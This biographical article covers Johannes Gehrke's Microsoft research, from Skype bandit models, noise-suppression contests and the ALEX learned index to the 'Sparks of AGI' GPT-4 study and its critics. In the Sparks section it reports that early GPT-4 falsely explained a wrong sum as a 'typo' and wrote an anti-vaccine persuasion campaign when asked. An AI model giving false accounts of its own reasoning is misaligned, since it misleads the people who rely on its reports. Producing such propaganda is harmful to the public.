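Resonance treats the choice as a contextual bandit problem. The model receives the context, such as the device and network type, picks one of a few options, and gets a score for that option only. It therefore has to try options that look worse from time to time. In these experiments it chose at random 20% of the time. With five options, it used the one that currently looked best in 84% of cases and each of the others in 4%.

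For each decision, Skype recorded the context, the option chosen, the probability of choosing it and the result. The probability is needed to correct for the favoured option appearing in the data far more often than the others. In the simplest correction, a result from an option with a 4% chance counts 25 times. A central service learned from these records and sent updated models back to people's devices, for example every four hours.

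Getting the context to the model was a large part of the work. The audio code knew whether a call had video, but other parts of Skype held the device and network type. Engineers keep such parts separate so that a change in one does not break another, and passing each new piece of information between them meant renegotiating several interfaces. A shared table of values was not enough, because the network could change during a call while a model was still using the old value.

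The team wrote a library called FeatureBroker to handle this. Each part of the program feeds its information into a named channel. The library keeps the values consistent and passes them to every model that needs them. The code that needs a decision reads it from another channel. Gupchup and colleagues reported that the library cut the work of adding a model from two months to two days, and they released it as open source.

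They compared each model with the old fixed number:

| | Audio buffer | Screen sharing | Network switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the number controls | How readily the buffer changes size | Sharp images against frozen ones | How long to wait |
| Options | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Different contexts | 14 | 440 | 390 |
| Measure | Poor-audio rating | Poor-video rating | Call duration |
| Improvement | 1.1% | 9.9% | 4.2% |
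| Size of model | 4 KB | 22 KB | 10 KB |

The audio buffer briefly holds back sound so that it plays smoothly even when data arrives unevenly. All three improvements were statistically significant, each based on millions of recorded uses. The gains were modest, but the models are tiny. The team hoped to do the same for hundreds of other settings, but it had no efficient way to find out which of Skype's thousands of fixed numbers were worth replacing.

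The audio and video ratings are technical estimates of quality, so they do not show directly that callers were happier. The third experiment measured minutes in the app, which Gehrke had said was not the goal. But longer calls may simply mean that fewer people gave up on a bad connection.

### Dogs, keyboards and a public contest

Deep networks were better suited to removing background noise. Older methods could remove a steady hum but were poor at removing sudden sounds such as a barking dog. Engineers mix clean speech with noise and train a network to recover the original speech. But a network that does well on such mixtures can do much worse on real calls, where voice and noise reach the same microphone in the same room.

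*The INTERSPEECH 2020 Deep Noise Suppression Challenge* (Reddy, Gopal and colleagues, 2020) describes a public contest that Gehrke and his colleagues ran on noise suppression. They released 500 hours of clean speech, taken from the best-sounding recordings in a volunteer audiobook collection, and about 70,000 clips of noise. They removed noise clips that contained speech so that networks would not learn to suppress voices. Half of the 600 clips in the final test were real recordings that paid contributors had made in noisy places.

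Human listeners scored the results from 1 to 5, because the usual automatic measures often don't match what people hear. Nineteen teams sent in 28 entries. The untreated clips averaged 2.85, and the best entry fast enough for live calls reached 3.42. It gained 0.87 points on artificial mixtures without echo but only 0.54 on real recordings. Four entries made the sound worse.

*INTERSPEECH 2021 Deep Noise Suppression Challenge* (2021) reported that even the best system was still "far from achieving superior speech quality" in difficult conditions. By the fourth contest, described by Dubey, Gopal and colleagues in *ICASSP 2022 Deep Noise Suppression Challenge* (2022), the test included mobile devices and checked whether speech recognition software could still make out the words.

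### ALEX and his continued database research

While he worked on Teams, Gehrke kept supervising interns on database projects, "just to keep my research muscle going". His Microsoft co-authors in dblp's *BibTeX records* include Ross Cutler, Chandan Reddy and Robert Aichner on papers about calls and meetings, and Donald Kossmann, Badrish Chandramouli and Umar Farooq Minhas on papers about databases.

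The second group applied machine learning to the index, one of the oldest parts of a database system. An index lets the system find a record without searching through all of them. The standard index, the B+Tree, keeps records in order of a key, such as a customer number, and reaches the right one by comparing keys at each level of a tree.

A learned index calculates roughly where the record should be. Suppose customer numbers from 0 to 999 are spread evenly over 100 slots. The position is then the number divided by ten and rounded down, so customer 437 should be in slot 43. Real keys are less regular, so the index uses many such formulas, each for a range in which the keys lie close to a straight line:

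position = ⌊a × key + b⌋.

Each formula needs only two stored numbers, a and b. Tim Kraska and colleagues had shown that such an index could be faster and much smaller than a B+Tree, but theirs could not handle changes. It packed the records tightly, so adding one in the middle meant moving everything after it and correcting the formulas.

Ding, Minhas and colleagues, including Kraska, solved this in *ALEX* (2019) by leaving gaps between the records. To add a record, ALEX calculates its position and puts it there if the slot is free and the records stay in order. Otherwise it finds the right place nearby and, if necessary, shifts a few records towards the closest gap. Once a block is 80% full, ALEX moves its records into a larger one or splits it, whichever it estimates will take less work, and adjusts the formula.

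ALEX puts records where its formulas predict them, which also makes later searches faster. If a record is not in the predicted slot, ALEX moves away from that slot in steps that double in size until it passes the key, then narrows the search.

The team tested ALEX on four datasets, starting with 100 million keys in each:

| Task | Speed compared with B+Tree | Size of index |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up records | Up to 4.1 times as fast | Up to 800 times smaller |
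| Looking up and adding records | Up to 4.0 times as fast | Up to 2,000 times smaller |
| Reading short ranges of records | Up to 2.3 times as fast | Up to 1,000 times smaller |

These are the best results for each task. ALEX gained least on keys that combined latitude and longitude, which are hard to fit with straight lines. On average, it took 50% longer to build than the B+Tree, and a B+Tree tuned for long ranges was faster when a query read more than 1,000 records in a row. The sizes exclude the records, which usually take up far more memory than the index, so the total saving is much smaller than it appears from the table. All the tests ran on a single processor thread with the data in main memory.

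Researchers still use ALEX as a reference design. *Poisoning Learned Index Structures* (2026) examines attacks on it and notes that robustness and security remain open challenges for learned indexes.

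## What did he do as head of the Redmond lab, and what has he said about AI?

In 2020 Gehrke became director of Microsoft Research Redmond while keeping a senior job in the Teams group. The lab, in the city where Microsoft has its headquarters, is one of several in the research division the company founded in 1991 to do basic and applied work in computer science. Microsoft Research's profile of Lili Cheng, the executive now responsible for the lab, describes its work as fundamental research in science and technology, including AI and computing.

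When Peter Lee took over the lab in 2010, the director reported to the head of Microsoft Research, according to Microsoft (2010). The clearest description of a director's duties comes from the sister lab in Asia, whose managing director, Lidong Zhou, was responsible for all research and development there and for work with universities and companies in the region. Gehrke's duties in Redmond were probably similar.

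Earlier directors had come from outside the company's product groups. Lee arrived from DARPA, the US military's research agency, and had run the computer science department at Carnegie Mellon University. Donald Kossmann, a database researcher who probably held the post just before Gehrke, had been a professor at ETH Zurich for 13 years, according to NCWIT, an organisation for women in computing. Gehrke had also been a professor, but he came to the lab after about eight years of building products. He stayed on as chief technology officer and head of machine learning for IC3, the service behind Teams, according to his speaker biography at MIT Technology Review. He was therefore responsible for long-term research as well as machine learning in a product already in daily use.

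Public sources do not link Gehrke to any particular decision about which projects the lab started or whom it hired. They mostly show him presenting the lab's work. In 2022, for example, he hosted a session on "planet-scale computing" at Microsoft's research summit. Microsoft Research's *Plenary* (2022) lists the session's subjects as new cloud hardware, better ways to run the cloud and future uses for it.

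### What he said about large models in 2022

Gehrke gave at least two talks on large AI models that year. In June, Microsoft posted excerpts from the first as *MIT Technology Review’s Future Compute Conference 2022* (Strong and Gehrke, 2022). They include about seven minutes on AI and creative work, five on medicine, four on Microsoft's approach to responsible AI, and two on large models and the future of software development. He also covered farming, climate change and simulating molecules.

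Gehrke gave the second talk, "Efficient, large scale AI", in Seoul on 9 November 2022, three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Samsung Research's *Samsung AI Forum 2022* (2022) lists the talk as 25 minutes long, followed by a panel discussion. He spoke about how to build large language models and put them to use, after the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski had spoken about whether they are intelligent.

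In the abstract for *Efficient, large scale AI*, published by Samsung Research and written in the first person, Gehrke called AI "a defining technology of our time". He said Microsoft wanted better models for its products, but also models that were "responsible and fair and mindful of emerging opportunities and risks". This is his clearest written statement on the risks of large models, but he did not name specific risks or say how serious he thought they were.

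Gehrke has made no known public statements on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), catastrophic risk or regulation. His remarks on responsible AI are too general to show what he thinks about these topics.

### How the "Sparks" paper tested GPT-4

The best-known paper Gehrke co-wrote as director appeared on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments on an early version of the model, which Microsoft's researchers could use before the public because the two companies were partners. The paper lists its 14 authors alphabetically, so Gehrke's fourth place doesn't indicate how much he contributed. The other authors include Peter Lee, who by then headed all of Microsoft Research, and Harsha Nori, one of the developers of InterpretML, the software that grew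 out of Gehrke's work on readable models.

GPT-4 is a large language model, a neural network trained on a huge amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It writes an answer by making one such prediction after another. Researchers usually test such models on standard sets of questions, but Bubeck and his co-authors did not know what text OpenAI had used for training. They had to assume that it included the questions and perhaps the answers.

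They therefore worked more like psychologists, inventing new tasks and asking follow-up questions to find out whether the model understood something or had only memorised it. To decide what to test, they started from a definition of intelligence that 52 psychologists signed in 1994. It includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas and learning quickly from experience.

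In the most famous test, the researchers asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams with code. OpenAI had trained this version only on text, not images. The drawing was crude but recognisable. To check that GPT-4 had not just copied existing code, the researchers altered the code, deleted the horn and asked the model to put it back, and it placed the horn on the head. They also made the original request three times over a month while OpenAI was still improving the model, and the unicorns became more detailed.

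The horn test is good evidence against simple copying, since nobody else had the altered code. But a few drawings cannot show how often the model succeeds at such tasks, and the researchers had not decided beforehand what would count as a pass.

Their programming tests were easier to score. They took 100 problems from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. All the problems had appeared after 8 October 2022, which was after the period covered by GPT-4's main training data. The table shows the percentage solved at the first attempt:

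| | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (early version) | 68.2 | 40.0 | 10.7 | 38.0 |
| text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model | 50.0 | 16.0 | 0.0 | 19.0 |
| LeetCode users | 72.2 | 37.7 | 7.0 | 38.2 |

GPT-4 solved twice as many problems as the older model and about as many as the website's users. With five attempts at each problem, it solved 53%. Its lead over people on the hard problems means little, because there were only 28 hard problems and it solved three.

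### Where GPT-4 failed

Simple arithmetic showed one of GPT-4's main weaknesses. The researchers gave it sums such as 7 × 4 + 8 × 8. It was right 58% of the time when all four numbers were below ten and it had to answer immediately. With numbers between 99 and 199, it was never right. When they told it to write out every step first, it got all the sums right with numbers up to 40 and 90% right with numbers up to 200.

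Writing out the steps helps GPT-4 because it does only a limited amount of calculation for each word, and the steps give it somewhere to store intermediate results. They help less when a task needs a plan before the first word, because the model cannot go back to change what it has written. The researchers asked for a short poem whose last sentence used the words of the first in reverse order and still made sense. GPT-4 reversed the words correctly, but the result was nonsense because the model had not chosen a first sentence that would also work backwards.

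GPT-4's explanations of its own answers were unreliable too. In one exchange it got a sum wrong, then reached the right total when the researchers asked for its working. When they pointed out the difference, it replied that the first answer had been a typo, which cannot be true of a program that doesn't type. GPT-4's explanation was more predicted text, whereas the curves in Gehrke's additive models show the actual calculation.

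The paper listed eight areas that needed work:

| Weakness | What it meant for GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Confidence | It could state a guess or an invention as firmly as a fact |
| Long-term memory | It kept nothing from one session to the next |
| Continual learning | Its knowledge stayed fixed once training ended |
| Personalisation | It could not adapt to a particular person or organisation over time |
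| Planning and conceptual leaps | It struggled with tasks that needed a plan or a new idea at the start |
| Transparency and consistency | Its explanations might not match how it had reached an answer |
| Fallacies and irrationality | It could repeat human biases and errors from its training data |
| Sensitivity to wording | A small change in a question could change the answer |

### What the paper concluded, and why critics objected

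Bubeck and his co-authors concluded that one could reasonably view GPT-4 as "an early (yet still incomplete) version of an artificial general intelligence (AGI) system". They meant it showed the abilities in the psychologists' definition across many subjects, at or near human level. They said it was not perfect, could not do everything a person can and had no goals of its own. They thought further progress might require a method that went beyond predicting the next word.

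The paper also discussed dangers. The early model lacked the safety training that OpenAI added later, and when the researchers asked it for a campaign to persuade parents not to vaccinate their children, it wrote one. They warned that giving such models the ability to act on their own would require great care over alignment and safety. The paper had 14 authors, and nothing shows whether Gehrke wrote or suggested any of this discussion.

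Cade Metz reported in The New York Times in May 2023 that outside experts could not verify the results, because OpenAI never released the version of GPT-4 that Microsoft's researchers had used. Microsoft described the public version as less powerful, he wrote. Bubeck said in a lecture that the unicorn had got worse when OpenAI trained the model to be safer, so a poor unicorn from the released GPT-4 would not disprove the paper. Maarten Sap, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon, told the Times that big companies were using the form of a research paper for publicity.

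An online essay, *Sparks of AGI dazzle computer scientists*, called the paper entertaining and persuasive but argued that the researchers should have stated proper hypotheses and tested them rigorously.

Bubeck and his co-authors had already conceded much of this. They described their approach as "somewhat subjective and informal" and said it might not meet the usual standards of scientific evaluation, but considered it a necessary first step. They also warned that the released model might give different answers.

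The objection is much stronger against the drawings than against the programming scores, since anyone can try a released model on new problems. The engineer Horace He did this that March with easy problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. GPT-4 solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones, which suggests that it had memorised many of the older solutions. The LeetCode result is harder to explain this way because the problems were new, although new practice problems often resemble old ones.

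Several of the weaknesses described in the paper have shrunk a lot since then. Developers now train models to work through a problem at length before answering, so the leading systems no longer struggle with sums like these. They also plan and carry out long tasks, and many products can store notes between sessions. But models still make confident mistakes and learn mainly through new rounds of training. Microsoft AI's *Hill-Climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* (2026) describes how the company trained a model for programming and then trained it further for spreadsheets. In Excel, the resulting model matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on the most common tasks at a lower cost.

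### His work on the Copilots

Gehrke's term as director ended in 2023. GeekWire reported that Desney Tan, a researcher in human-computer interaction, later ran the lab and has since left Microsoft after 21 years. By April 2026 the lab was part of Microsoft Research Americas under Lili Cheng, along with the labs in New England, New York and Montreal.

Gehrke later worked on the Copilots, Microsoft's assistants based on large language models. In October 2024, his Microsoft profile described his work on them as "AI modeling and infrastructure" and still listed him as head of machine learning for IC3. Modelling usually means choosing, training and adapting the models, while infrastructure is the computers and software needed to run them. The profile did not identify which models or systems he was responsible for.

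One of the assistants, Microsoft 365 Copilot, also depends on the Microsoft Graph, the successor to the Office Graph he had helped build a decade earlier. A language model on its own has no information about a company's private files. When an employee asks Copilot to prepare them for a meeting, it uses the Microsoft Graph to find relevant emails and documents that the employee has permission to open, then gives them to the language model along with the request. This partly makes up for the lack of memory and personalisation described in the "Sparks" paper, because the model can use information about the employee's work without having been trained on it.

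The Decoder's *Microsoft restructures AI division to chase superintelligence* later reported that Microsoft was merging its business and consumer Copilot teams into one organisation, with AI models as one of its four areas. It is unclear where Gehrke's job fits into the new organisation, or whether he still holds the post described in 2024.
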